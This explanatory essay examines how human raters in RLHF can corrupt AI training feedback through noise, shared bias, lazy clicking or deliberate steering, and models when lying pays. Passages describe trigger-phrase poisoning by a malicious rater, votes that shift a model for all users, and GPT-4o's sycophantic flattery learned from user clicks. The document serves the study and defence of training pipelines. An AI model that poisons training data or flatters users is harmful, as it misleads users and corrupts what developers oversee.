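# Strategic manipulation by human raters compared with noise and systematic bias in AI training feedback

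## How human ratings train a model, and four ways they can be wrong

Developers train AI chatbots partly on people's opinions of the chatbots' answers. A person reads two replies to the same question and marks the one they think is better. Developers convert many thousands of these choices into a numerical score that guides further training. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the people who judge the replies are called raters. They include paid contractors, specialists, ordinary users and visitors to public comparison websites.

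Raters make mistakes mostly through carelessness or shared tastes they don't notice. Some might also deliberately rate the worse answer higher because they want the model to behave in a certain way. Some people think this hardly matters, because most raters work for a wage, often without knowing whose model they are training, and each supplies a small fraction of the data. Others think the danger grows as more people depend on AI models, because more people then have a reason to manipulate them.

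### From a comparison to a trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already answer questions instead of just continuing a text. Next, they collect human comparisons of answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the first model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 system that established this approach, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the last step. When several raters judge the same pair, someone also has to decide how to combine their judgments, for example by majority vote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*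 (Coyne, 2026) counts this as a separate step.

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. To connect those numbers with human choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

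Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 should prefer A. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result, because only the difference between the scores matters.

Fitting the reward model reverses this process, working from raters' choices to scores. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the rater chose. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 for a vote for A and 1.31 for a vote for B. A vote for B narrows the gap between the two scores, and a vote for A widens it. The size of the penalty's slope with respect to that gap is 0.73 for a vote for B and 0.27 for a vote for A. (If this pair were all the data, the two effects would balance at 73 votes for A and 27 for B.) A surprising label therefore moves the scores more than an expected one does,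 whatever the reason for the surprise.

The formula allows for some human error by treating disagreement between raters as common when two answers have similar scores and rare when the scores are far apart. But the score does not necessarily measure quality. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a messier process, in which the score stands for whatever the raters were responding to in the answers they saw. For example, if they were responding to length, developers get a model that rewards length.

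### Four reasons for one wrong label

Suppose a user has $5,000 in savings, owes $5,000 on a credit card at 22 percent interest, and asks what to do first. Answer A advises paying off the card and explains why in two sentences. Answer B is long and neatly bulleted, and recommends putting the savings into a particular cryptocurrency and paying off the card later from the gains. The rater is instructed to choose the answer with the better advice, which is A, but marks B.

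The rater may have mixed up left and right six hours into a shift, and would probably choose A tomorrow. Errors like this are called noise. They fall in no consistent direction, so their effect shrinks as developers average over more labels.

Alternatively, the rater may have read both answers and sincerely found B better because its bullet points and length made it look thorough. If many raters react that way, collecting more labels will only reinforce the mistake in the reward model. Systematic bias consists of errors that many people make in the same direction without intending to. Lambert lists several biases found in preference data, including a preference for long answers, certain formatting and flattery, and a tendency to give too much weight to an answer's opening words.

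A third possibility is that the rater read neither answer and chose B because it is longer. The job pays by the task, and choosing the longer answer usually gets past the checks. This rater is gaming for pay and has no interest in what the model learns. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes a 5-million-yuan order for training data that passed through layers of subcontractors until the price fell to between 1.5 and 3 yuan an item. Only the first 5 percent of the data was carefully labeled, and the rest was filler. Pay rules can push honest people toward careless work too. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications specialist recalls a client that sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for anything that ran over.

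Finally, the rater may have read both answers and seen that A was the better advice, but marked B because they own the cryptocurrency and want the model to recommend it. This is steering, which means reporting something other than one's true judgment in order to change what the model learns. Raters may also steer for reasons other than money. A rater who wants a model to be slightly more cautious might mark the most timid answer every time, even when it is plainly useless, because they expect other raters to favor less cautious answers.

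Whether a label is wrong depends on the job the developer has given the rater, and Coyne distinguishes three jobs. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case a label is wrong if the designers would overrule it. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, in which case a label is wrong if it doesn't match the fact or the community's actual opinion. Or a representative group of raters may have the authority to decide how the model behaves. There may then be no outside standard for their labels to meet, and what looks like a shared bias may be the outcome of the vote. The wording of the question also matters for steering. A rater who answers "Which best fits company policy?" according to personal politics, in order to shift the model, is misreporting, but the same answer would be honest if the question were "Which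 do you prefer?"

The developer receives the same record in all four versions of the credit-card case: a prompt, two answers and a mark for B. The penalty in the fitting step depends on that mark and the two scores, not on the rater's motive.

Collecting more labels from the same person does not necessarily reveal how careful that person is, as a calculation in *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) shows. The paper studies chatbot users who choose between answers from two different models. Each user has an attentiveness η, which ranges from 0 for someone who chooses at random to 1 for someone who chooses with full care. If fully attentive users prefer the first model's answers with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η picks them with probability 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2). A user who picks the first model 60 percent of the time could therefore be fully attentive, if μ is 0.6, or have an attentiveness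 of only 0.2, if μ is 1. More clicks from that user cannot distinguish the two explanations, so the company needs another way to estimate μ. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of comparisons. The method is still designed to find careless users, and because η cannot be negative, it cannot represent someone who deliberately prefers the worse answer. The cryptocurrency owner, who is diligent on every other subject, could easily pass as an attentive user.

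### Strategic and adversarial raters

A dishonest rater can be modeled as either strategic or adversarial, and the two assumptions lead to different remedies. A strategic rater has a goal for the trained model and lies only when lying serves that goal. The cryptocurrency owner labels recipes and computer code honestly, lies about investment advice, and would stop lying if the rules made it useless. An adversarial rater is a worst-case assumption about someone who knows the training method in detail, may coordinate with others, and chooses whichever labels do the most damage, whether or not any real person would have a reason to.

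A defence that works against adversarial raters also works against the same number of strategic raters. But it requires a cap on that number, because if adversaries supply most of the labels and the developer has no other information, no calculation can recover the truth. Analysts of strategic raters don't need the cap. They can assume that every rater would lie if lying worked, then look for rules under which lying doesn't work. They do have to assume something about what raters want, and the guarantee doesn't cover raters who don't fit that assumption.

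### Who the raters are

Contractors do much of the paid work, through intermediary firms. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report, gives average pay of $31 an hour for AI trainers and $75 to $200 for licensed professionals in medicine, law and finance. The figures come from Mercor, a company that recruits specialists for AI developers. Many contractors know little about where their work goes. The Verge's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* follows a woman whom Mercor hired to write prompts, model answers and marking criteria. She enjoyed the work, but nobody told her whose model it was for or what the project was meant to achieve. As far as such reports show, contractors want the fee and the next assignment.

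Hired experts are in the same commercial position, except that they know the subject better than most of the people who might check them. Business Insider's *Inside the unseen operation to turbocharge Claude Code* describes about 1,000 software engineers giving feedback on Anthropic's coding tool, some at $280 a task. Experts' incentives can be odd. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, by circe, describes a mathematics student who earned nothing for a problem if the model solved it quickly, so he had reason to prefer problems on which the model failed.

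Ordinary users rate answers when they click a thumbs-up or choose between two replies. They know better than any contractor what they meant by their question and whether the reply helped, but they have no particular reason to click carefully. Cai and Li point out that a standard check on paid raters, slipping in questions with known answers, can't be used here because users write their own questions.

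Voters on public comparison sites have more mixed purposes. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site ranks the models by these votes. Of all these groups, voters see most clearly what their choice affects, and they may well favour one of the companies behind the models. Anonymity makes it harder to act on that preference, unless the voter recognises a model by its style.

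### What human labels still do

Developers now use other kinds of feedback alongside human comparisons. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, and developers train the model directly on the result. Elsewhere, a language model can compare answers in place of a person, sometimes using written principles. Anthropic, for example, has given its Claude models the principle "Please choose the response that is most respectful of everyone's privacy." Developers also have language models grade answers against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt.

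These methods now do much of the work that raters used to do, but companies still use raters. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) describes both training towards a written constitution and paying workers to help improve the company's models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. In 2025, contractors told Business Insider that they had compared and ranked models for a Meta project. Users also provide ratings through their clicks. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) explains that the company starts from written principles and uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals to teach its models how to apply them. An update in April 2025 added a further reward signal based on those clicks, which OpenAI later listed among the likely causes of the model's excessive flattery.

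Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the preference data comes from people. Anthropic gives no quantities, and Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI data in the latest models is unknown. He is confident that human data has not been fully replaced, and reports that the industry regards it as a substantial competitive advantage. Some studies he cites got the best results by sending a set of difficult comparisons to people and most of the rest to a model. His rule of thumb is that human labels are high in noise and low in bias, and AI labels are the reverse. He also lists biases in human data, so "low" can only mean lower than in AI labels. Still, the rule suggests that a developer who switches to AI feedback changes the mix of errors as well as the cost.

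Spending figures are a poor guide to how much preference labelling AI companies buy. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories pay American data-labelling firms about $500 million a year, but that sum covers much more than preference labels. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) says demand in China is moving from simple labelling to designing tasks, practice environments and automatic checkers. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of the Verge report, AI companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to write down what counts as good work in fields with no objective test.

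A person who writes a rubric criterion can be tired, biased, underpaid or scheming, just like a person who compares two answers. But the criterion applies to every answer the model produces for that prompt during training, while a comparison is one label among many thousands.

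## The case that paid raters have neither motive nor means to steer models

A contractor would have a motive to steer a chatbot with false ratings only if they cared how it behaved after the job ended. To succeed, they would also have to know which false ratings would help, supply enough of the data to make a difference, and avoid being dismissed. Skeptics of steering think most paid raters meet none of these conditions.

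Nobody seems to have published this argument in full. The closest statement is in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024), which compares model training with elections. Dai and Fleisig call protection against strategic lying "a less pressing concern" when there are very many possible answers and the result is a scoring rule instead of a single winner. They also suggest that poor incentives, incomplete directions and cognitive biases are "perhaps more common" than strategic raters. They give each point only a sentence or so, so the rest of the case has to come from other authors, some of whom reject its conclusion.

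### Pay that does not depend on the model

Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, hires raters as independent contractors and pays them by the task, according to Arends (2026) in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*. Under such terms, the rater who marks answer B in the credit-card example earns the same fee whether or not the finished model recommends cryptocurrency.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, express this kind of motive as a formula. They write the rater's utility, meaning how well off the rater ends up, as

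U = G(w) − E(η)

Here w is the payment and G(w) is its value to the rater. As in Cai and Li's calculation, η is the fraction of comparisons that get the rater's full attention. E(η) is the burden of that effort. The company sets a pay rule, and the rater then picks the η that maximizes U. The formula doesn't include the trained model's behavior, so this rater may be lazy but has no reason to steer the model. Liu and colleagues explicitly decline to assume bad intentions. They expect poor labels because raters get exhausted or lack expertise, and because unchecked raters will save effort by answering at random.

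This is an assumption about motives, and other researchers make a different one. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a rater's payoff is how much that rater values the trained model, with no term for wages. The paper also assumes that raters are representative of the population whose preferences the model should follow. This setup would fit members of the public whom a company consults about a model they will use, but it fits a contractor much less well, especially one who never learns which model the work went into. Much of the other research that treats training as a kind of voting assumes that ratings are truthful, as the paper notes, so skeptics can't cite that research as evidence of honesty.

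Some raters clearly have a grievance about what they are building. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a 2025 survey of 160 American data workers by AWU-CWA, a technology workers' union, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. In it, 36 percent of respondents believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs, though unhappy workers may be overrepresented because the organizers recruited through social media and worker networks. A skeptic would reply that these workers also need the money, since 86 percent worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and that one person's false labels would hardly delay the replacement.

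### Little choice and little information

A rater with a motive to steer a model may not get the opportunity. Dai and Fleisig point out that each rater sees only a small subset of the possible answers, with no guarantee of which ones. A rater who owns cryptocurrency, for example, might label recipes for a month and never receive a question about investment.

Raters also may not know whom they are working for. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, writes that advertisements for data work very commonly omit the final client and give projects nicknames. One project on the Telus platform, which paid Egyptians to record imitation security-camera footage, was called "Spoofy Doo". Raters can't be sure that anyone will use their labels, either. Lambert describes a typical preference-data contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, and he expects buyers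 to discard a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems. Developers then mix what remains with other people's labels and often with AI-generated data. Liu and colleagues consider it nearly impossible, even for the company that trained the model, to judge one rater's work from the finished model. A rater who lies therefore gets no useful feedback on whether the lies work.

A lie can also backfire if the rater doesn't know how others will score. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with scores from 0 to 10. One rater thinks an answer deserves a 3, and two others give it a 6. If the company averages the scores, honest reporting produces a 5. By reporting 0, the first rater lowers the average to 4, closer to the 3 they wanted. But suppose the other two had given the answer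 a 1. The same lie would have lowered the average from about 1.7 to 0.7, further from 3. To lie effectively, the rater has to know roughly what the others think, and it helps to know how the company combines the scores.

Conitzer and colleagues accept that such ignorance might reduce the incentive to manipulate, but say that nobody can rely on it. They compare relying on it to keeping a computer system secure by hoping nobody finds out how it works. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise describes raters as strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule".

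The secrecy is already incomplete. Several workers in the union survey knew that their projects were for Google, and one explained how he compared two versions of its search algorithm. Some lies also require little knowledge. In a pairwise comparison, a rater who wants a more cautious model can choose the more cautious answer every time. That will push the model in the direction the rater wants whatever the other raters choose, although it could push too far if they do the same. Raters' limited information therefore protects fairly well against clever manipulation but poorly against this crude kind.

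### Raters who apply the developer's rules

Skeptics can also argue that many raters apply a company's guidelines rather than express their own preferences. The company hires them to do this, much as a bank hires someone to apply its lending policy, and it can correct or dismiss them if they do it badly.

Coyne calls this the extension model, in which raters extend the designers' judgment, and distinguishes it from the evidence model and the authority model. Coyne argues that each model suits different tasks and different checks.

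| Model | What the rater supplies | Checks that fit | Example task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The answer the designers would give | Comparison with designers' labels; agreement among raters | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about facts | Knowledge of the subject | Agreement among raters | Is this advice on medication dosage correct? |
| Evidence about community views | What the community thinks | Neither of these | Is it offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music? |
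| Authority | A decision on the public's behalf | Neither of these | Should the chatbot take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? |

Coyne's clearest example of extension is InstructGPT. The OpenAI researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences", and they answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They used 75 percent agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff when selecting raters. Someone with an agenda would have had to hide it well enough to pass this screening, and the researchers could overrule any label they disliked.

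By contrast, in Anthropic's early work on RLHF, published the same year, researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They did not filter raters by agreement, and banned only a small number whose work was very poor. In that project, a rater pushing a cause would have looked much like one with unusual opinions.

Even a company that wants its raters to apply a policy may not make this clear. Coyne notes that InstructGPT's raters were told to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but not whether to follow the company's idea of harm, the community's or their own. Outsiders would most like to influence a chatbot on questions such as political controversies, which Coyne would often assign to the authority model. Comparing raters with the designers makes no sense under that model, because its purpose is to let raters disagree with the designers.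 The extension premise works best for matters like tone, where few people have much reason to steer the chatbot.

### Comparing the gain with the risk

The separate premises fit together as a test of whether lying is worthwhile. A self-interested rater gains from steering only if

I × V > p × L

I is the rater's influence, the fraction of the desired change that their false labels would bring about. V is what the whole change would be worth to them in dollars. On the other side, p is how much the false labels would raise their chance of losing the work, and L is what they would otherwise have earned from it. The test assumes a tenth of the change is worth a tenth of V, and it leaves out guilt.

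Suppose a rater has an influence of 0.001, a 5 percent chance of detection and $20,000 of future work at risk. The expected loss is 0.05 × $20,000, or $1,000. The expected gain is larger only if the rater values the change at more than $1,000 / 0.001, or $1 million. A person with a few thousand dollars in cryptocurrency has no reason to take that risk.

The numbers are invented but plausible. The median worker in the union survey earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. An influence of 0.001 is one rater's average share in a pool of 1,000, about the number of engineers in Business Insider's account of Anthropic's coding project.

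Some theory also supports equating a rater's influence with their share of the labels. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) defines a model's impact as, roughly, how far and in what direction its choices between answers depart from coin flips. Under certain assumptions, the trained model's impact is the average of the impacts that each rater's reported preferences would have produced alone, weighted by that rater's share of the labels. The paper also proves that raters can manipulate this procedure. A rater with a small share has less to gain by lying, but still has something to gain, so the skeptical argument also depends on the risk that raters who lie will be dismissed.

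The same arithmetic explains why skeptics worry much more about careless raters. Someone who clicks without reading saves time whether or not their ratings affect the model. With the same 5 percent risk and the same $20,000 at stake, careless clicking is worthwhile once it saves more than $1,000 worth of time. At $15 an hour, that is about 67 hours, or a little over two weeks of the median worker's paid time. The threshold for steering is a thousand times higher. A company that knows only that its raters are self-interested should therefore expect many more of them to cut corners than to manipulate the model.

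### Assumptions behind the million dollars

The result depends heavily on the rater having a small share. About 40 contractors worked on InstructGPT, according to Toloka, a company that sells training data. Their average share was 2.5 percent, which lowers the threshold from $1 million to $40,000 if the other numbers stay the same. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which relays reporting by 404 Media, mentions recent projects with more than 10,000 contractors, where the threshold for an average rater would be above $10 million.

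Averages can mislead, though, because the calculation in *Algorithmic Impact* assumes that each rater has the same share of every kind of question. If ten doctors label all the questions about one disease, each has a tenth of the influence on that subject, no matter how many people rate other things, and the threshold is only $10,000. A doctor with a financial interest in one of the treatments could easily value the change that much.

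The example also assumes that the rater acts alone. If 100 raters with an influence of 0.001 each worked together, they might achieve a tenth of the change they wanted. Each would still risk $1,000, so the plan would be worthwhile for anyone who valued the full change at more than $10,000. But they would have to trust each other. Each rater's own labels would still contribute only a thousandth of the change, so each would do better to label honestly while the other 99 lied.

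Self-interest matters because it limits V. Hardly any contractor could make $1 million from a change in a chatbot's advice, but someone who cared about other people might count the benefits to all the chatbot's users. If a million users would each be $2 better off, the change is worth $2 million, and a thousandth of that is $2,000. A rater who cared as much about strangers' money as their own would take the risk. Few people are that generous, but some make sacrifices of this size for political or moral causes.

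Other raters may not weigh the consequences of their ratings at all. One contractor in the IBTimes Australia article sometimes chose the worst output on purpose, while doubting that it made much difference. The argument that raters lack motive and means predicts this doubt, but it doesn't explain why the contractor deliberately chose badly anyway.

The 5 percent chance of detection is probably the weakest number in the example. In the union survey, 31 percent of workers had been suspended, usually without pay, and only 14 percent said their employer's standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. If suspensions are that unpredictable, honest raters also run a considerable risk, and steering may add little to it. Fear could still deter people who overestimate how much the company can see.

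Catching a subtle liar is difficult for the company too. Liu and colleagues calculated that, on three of the four datasets they examined, an expert would have to inspect roughly 100 to 500 labels to distinguish a careful rater from a careless one. They consider this infeasible for a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, since a company that could afford so much expert time might as well have the experts do the labeling. They propose instead showing raters some comparisons twice and checking whether the answers match. A person who clicks at random will match only half the time, but a person who lies consistently will match as often as an honest one. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, concludes that test questions with known answers should have highly certain answers and look like ordinary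 tasks. The cryptocurrency owner could answer correctly when the better answer was obvious and lie only when it was debatable. If careful lying reduced the chance of detection to 0.5 percent, the original threshold of $1 million would fall to $100,000.

The risk of losing future work also does little to deter manipulation by raters whose jobs are about to end. Arends reports that Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company, announced in April 2026 that it was laying off more than 1,000 workers in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract.

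For ordinary users and public voters, the right-hand side of the test is close to zero. They have no wages to lose, and Cai and Li consider contracts and performance tests infeasible for anonymous users. Many of them also write their own prompts, so they don't have to wait for a useful comparison. Someone already voting on Arena can click the other button with no extra effort, so even a slight preference for one company is reason enough to lie. The result is protected because most visitors don't care who wins and each has a tiny share of the votes. Even that tiny share is uncertain online, where, as Conitzer and colleagues note, a voting system may have to deal with people who use several accounts.

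## The case that rising stakes make manipulation worthwhile

The skeptics' test is that a lie is worthwhile when the rater's influence times the value of the change exceeds the expected loss from getting caught. Someone who worries about steering can accept this test and still expect steering, because the $1 million threshold assumed a large pool of raters who each had a job to protect. Companies now also take judgments from small expert panels, users and the public, and none of these groups is both large and made up of people with a job to protect.

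### From saboteurs to interested parties

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) imagined a malicious rater who picks a trigger phrase and prefers harmful answers whenever it appears, so that the finished model misbehaves in response to the phrase. They thought it unclear how feasible such attacks were, and classed the problem as one that better methods could address within RLHF. They also warned that cost would push companies to take free data from users of their products, some of it biased or poisoned.

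Later authors worry about people with more ordinary motives. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests that raters might misreport to "amplify specific biases and reinforce narratives favorable to their views". Such a rater may otherwise want the model to work well.

Conitzer and colleagues think that developers choosing who gives feedback should ideally take account of everyone the system affects, and they expect those people to give conflicting input. Following this advice makes the process fairer, but it also replaces raters who don't care how the model turns out with raters who do.

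*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* extends the list of possible manipulators to users and red-teamers, the people who try to provoke a model into bad behavior. Both groups can influence training through the comparisons they supply and the answers they choose. The paper describes stopping them from steering models "toward harmful or partisan behaviors" as an unsolved problem, and compares them to social media users who rewrite their posts to get past a filter. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise says developers should plan for "ideologically motivated" labelers before training a reward model. Both papers describe what raters would have reason to do, which is weaker than evidence that raters do it.

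### A larger audience

The value of changing a chatbot's behavior depends partly on how many people use it and what they use it for. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier.

This makes little difference to a contractor who cares only about money. But suppose a rater values a dollar for a stranger as much as one cent for themselves, and believes a certain change would make every user $2 better off. With a million users, the change is worth $20,000 to this rater. If the rater's influence is 0.001, the gain from manipulating is $20, far below the expected loss of $1,000 in the skeptics' example. If the rater's wages, share of the labels and chance of getting caught stay the same, the gain rises to $1,000 with 50 million users, which is enough to break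 even, and to $10,000 with 500 million.

The calculation only works if the rater's influence doesn't shrink as the audience grows. That is plausible for contractors, since a company with ten times as many users doesn't necessarily need ten times as many paid raters. It is less plausible for users who rate answers themselves, because their numbers grow with the audience and each person's share falls. The rater must also believe that honest labels would produce a worse model, so someone who cares about strangers but trusts the company's guidelines has no reason to lie.

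### Ten experts instead of a thousand raters

Each rater has more influence on a small panel, so manipulation can be worthwhile at lower stakes. Raising an expert's influence from 0.001 to 0.1, as in the example of the ten doctors, lowers the break-even value from $1 million to $10,000 if each expert still has a 5 percent risk of losing $20,000 of work.

Experts usually earn more than other raters, which raises the threshold if the work lasts. At $150 an hour for 20 hours a week, an expert with a year of work ahead has about $150,000 to lose, so the expected loss is $7,500 and the threshold is $75,000. But an expert hired for a single 40-hour project has at most $6,000 at risk, and the threshold drops to $3,000. Many experts also have another job to return to. The most vulnerable arrangement is therefore a brief project with a few experts, even if each is well paid.

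The panel of ten is hypothetical, but companies do use expert panels, and the best-documented one is much larger. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors. If they all had equal influence, the threshold would be $170,000. But some wrote ideal answers, some rated the safety of responses and some gave general advice, so fewer people may have contributed to any one kind of judgment.

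The clinicians rated responses on a narrow subject with large consequences. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time. OpenAI presents this as professional disagreement, and it probably is, but a clinician with an agenda could differ from colleagues on a quarter of the responses without looking unusual.

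Experts who fear replacement have a different motive. Suppose an accountant earns $100,000 a year and would gain another year of work if a model learned accounting badly. In a pool of 1,000 raters, the accountant's expected gain from sabotage would be $100. On a panel of ten, it would be $10,000, which is ten times the expected loss in the original example. The union survey of data workers suggests that this fear is common, but the idea that experts act on it is conjecture.

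The plan would also be hard to carry out. A slight slant toward one drug can escape notice, but a model that can't do accounting will fail the developer's tests. The developer can then hire other accountants, and a competitor may train a better model in the meantime, so even ten accountants working together might not delay a capable model by a year.

### A few human labels behind many AI labels

Developers can also use fewer human raters by having language models extend the raters' judgments. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, assembled 40 million comparisons and trained their reward models on 26 million of them. People labeled part of the first million or so. The last stage, which covered everything after that, involved no further human labeling.

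The human labels still guided that stage. Language models judged each new comparison using similar comparisons that people had labeled as examples. The researchers also trained a separate reward model on the human-verified labels alone and used it to help decide which of the remaining comparisons to keep.

Using AI to multiply human labels doesn't by itself give any rater more influence. If 1,000 raters each provide labels that guide 26 times as many AI labels, each rater still accounts for a thousandth of the result. Each rater's influence rises when the developer responds by hiring only ten raters. Developers have good reason to keep at least a few. In a test of the first round, filtering the data with language models alone raised the reward model's average score by only 0.1 points, while human filtering left it 2.3 points above the starting model.

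One step in the process could favor a liar. After training a reward model, the researchers compared its predictions with the human labels, then searched for similar comparisons to label next. The number they looked for depended on p, the probability the reward model had given to the human's choice:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = 8(1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

An obvious choice with p = 0.9 led to one new comparison, while a choice that the reward model had got wrong led to eight. This is a sensible way to find gaps in what the model has learned, but false labels are also likely to contradict its predictions. A rater who lies could therefore trigger eight times as many new comparisons as one who gives an obvious, honest answer.

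The lie wouldn't necessarily spread to all eight. Several language models judged each new comparison, and the human examples they saw could include honest labels that contradicted the false one. That protection is weaker if the same person labeled most of the examples on the subject. Liu, Zeng and colleagues were studying data quality and required annotators to follow a strict protocol that included checking facts with a search engine. The danger is inferred from their published procedure, and they don't report anyone exploiting it.

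### Raters with no wages to lose

The warning from Casper and colleagues about free data now applies to an established practice. The clearest example is OpenAI's April 2025 update, which used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a training reward. Clicks also influenced the decision to release it. According to OpenAI, a small number of users tried the new model before launch, and the company recorded their clicks and their choices between versions. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users seemed to like it. The company began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started.

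Users apparently enjoyed agreeable answers, so the episode is an example of systematic bias and did not require anyone to lie. But it shows that a small sample of users can affect what everyone else receives. OpenAI said it planned to add, before some launches, an opt-in "alpha" phase for people interested in giving feedback. Volunteers would probably include more people with strong views about the model than a random sample would.

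Manipulating ratings for commercial gain mainly takes time. Suppose a company would earn $1 million if a chatbot recommended its product, and ten million accounts provide ratings. One account's share of the change is worth 10 cents, which is too little to justify a person's time. If software could operate an account for one cent, the company would still profit, and it would want as many accounts as it could get. The chatbot's developer would presumably look for such accounts and may discard most of their ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment that changed a model's answers for all users with only the prompts and votes available to an ordinary user. It is conjecture that businesses or political campaigns are doing this to commercial chatbots.

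Public consultation gives people a more direct say. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide about how the company's models should behave. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out the behavior it wants, and changed the Spec in response to some disagreements. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes further investment in this kind of public feedback.

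A survey participant provides about the same share of the feedback as a contractor in a pool of 1,000. Like a voter on Arena, the participant has no job to lose and doesn't need to wait for a relevant question. However, OpenAI decides which changes to adopt. A participant who honestly states their view is also giving the company what it asked for, so manipulation would mean exaggerating that view or pretending to hold another.

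An organized group could do this more effectively than one person. If 100 of the 1,000 participants in a consultation belonged to the group, they would supply a tenth of the answers. They would have little to risk, whereas contractors who conspire are each tempted to leave the risk to the others. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest that people might delegate their right to give feedback, and that delegates might pass it on again. A delegate who collected 5 percent of the rights would have 50 times the influence of an average participant in a consultation of 1,000. Organized manipulation of model consultations is also conjecture, and it would be harder where the company selects participants at random.

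Customers who share a model can have a large stake in how it behaves and a large say in its training. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider hospitals in one city, or departments in one company, that pay jointly to adapt a language model. Each group reports how much it values different answers, and the provider trains the model to maximize the total value. A hospital that mildly dislikes one kind of answer can report that it has no value at all, making the model less likely to produce it. It could also overstate its staff numbers to give its preferences more weight. Sun and colleagues argue that the growing economic importance of language models makes honest reporting as critical as the training algorithm. They present the joint purchase as a potential scenario, so the example is better evidence about incentives than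 about current practice.

### Outside money

An outside sponsor could give contractors a motive they otherwise lack. In the original example, a rater who lies faces an expected loss of $1,000, so a sponsor would have to pay more than that. A drug company that paid 100 such raters slightly over $1,000 each would spend about $100,000 for a tenth of the change it wanted. This would be profitable if the full change were worth more than about $1 million to the company. That is the same threshold as before, but it now applies to a company's profits instead of a contractor's savings. Paying each rater separately also removes the temptation to let the others do the lying.

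The sponsor would struggle to find the right raters, because contractors often don't know which model they are training. It also couldn't see their labels, so a rater could take the money and label honestly. If each person approached had a 2 percent chance of reporting the offer, the chance that at least one of 100 would report it is 87 percent. With one expert on a panel of ten, the sponsor could get the same tenth of the change with a 2 percent chance of exposure. Sponsored rating of this kind is conjecture as well, but small panels would make it considerably easier.

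### The skeptics' reply

A skeptic can accept most of these examples because they concern open or concentrated channels. They don't apply to a contractor who labels assorted questions alongside 10,000 others, for whom the threshold is still above $10 million. Coyne's distinction between raters' jobs supports the same division, since a company can ask the public to decide a few contested questions and still have contractors apply its own policy to everything else. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* also gives the skeptic some theoretical support. It proves that RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule in the limiting case where raters can misstate only which answer they prefer, not how strongly they prefer it.

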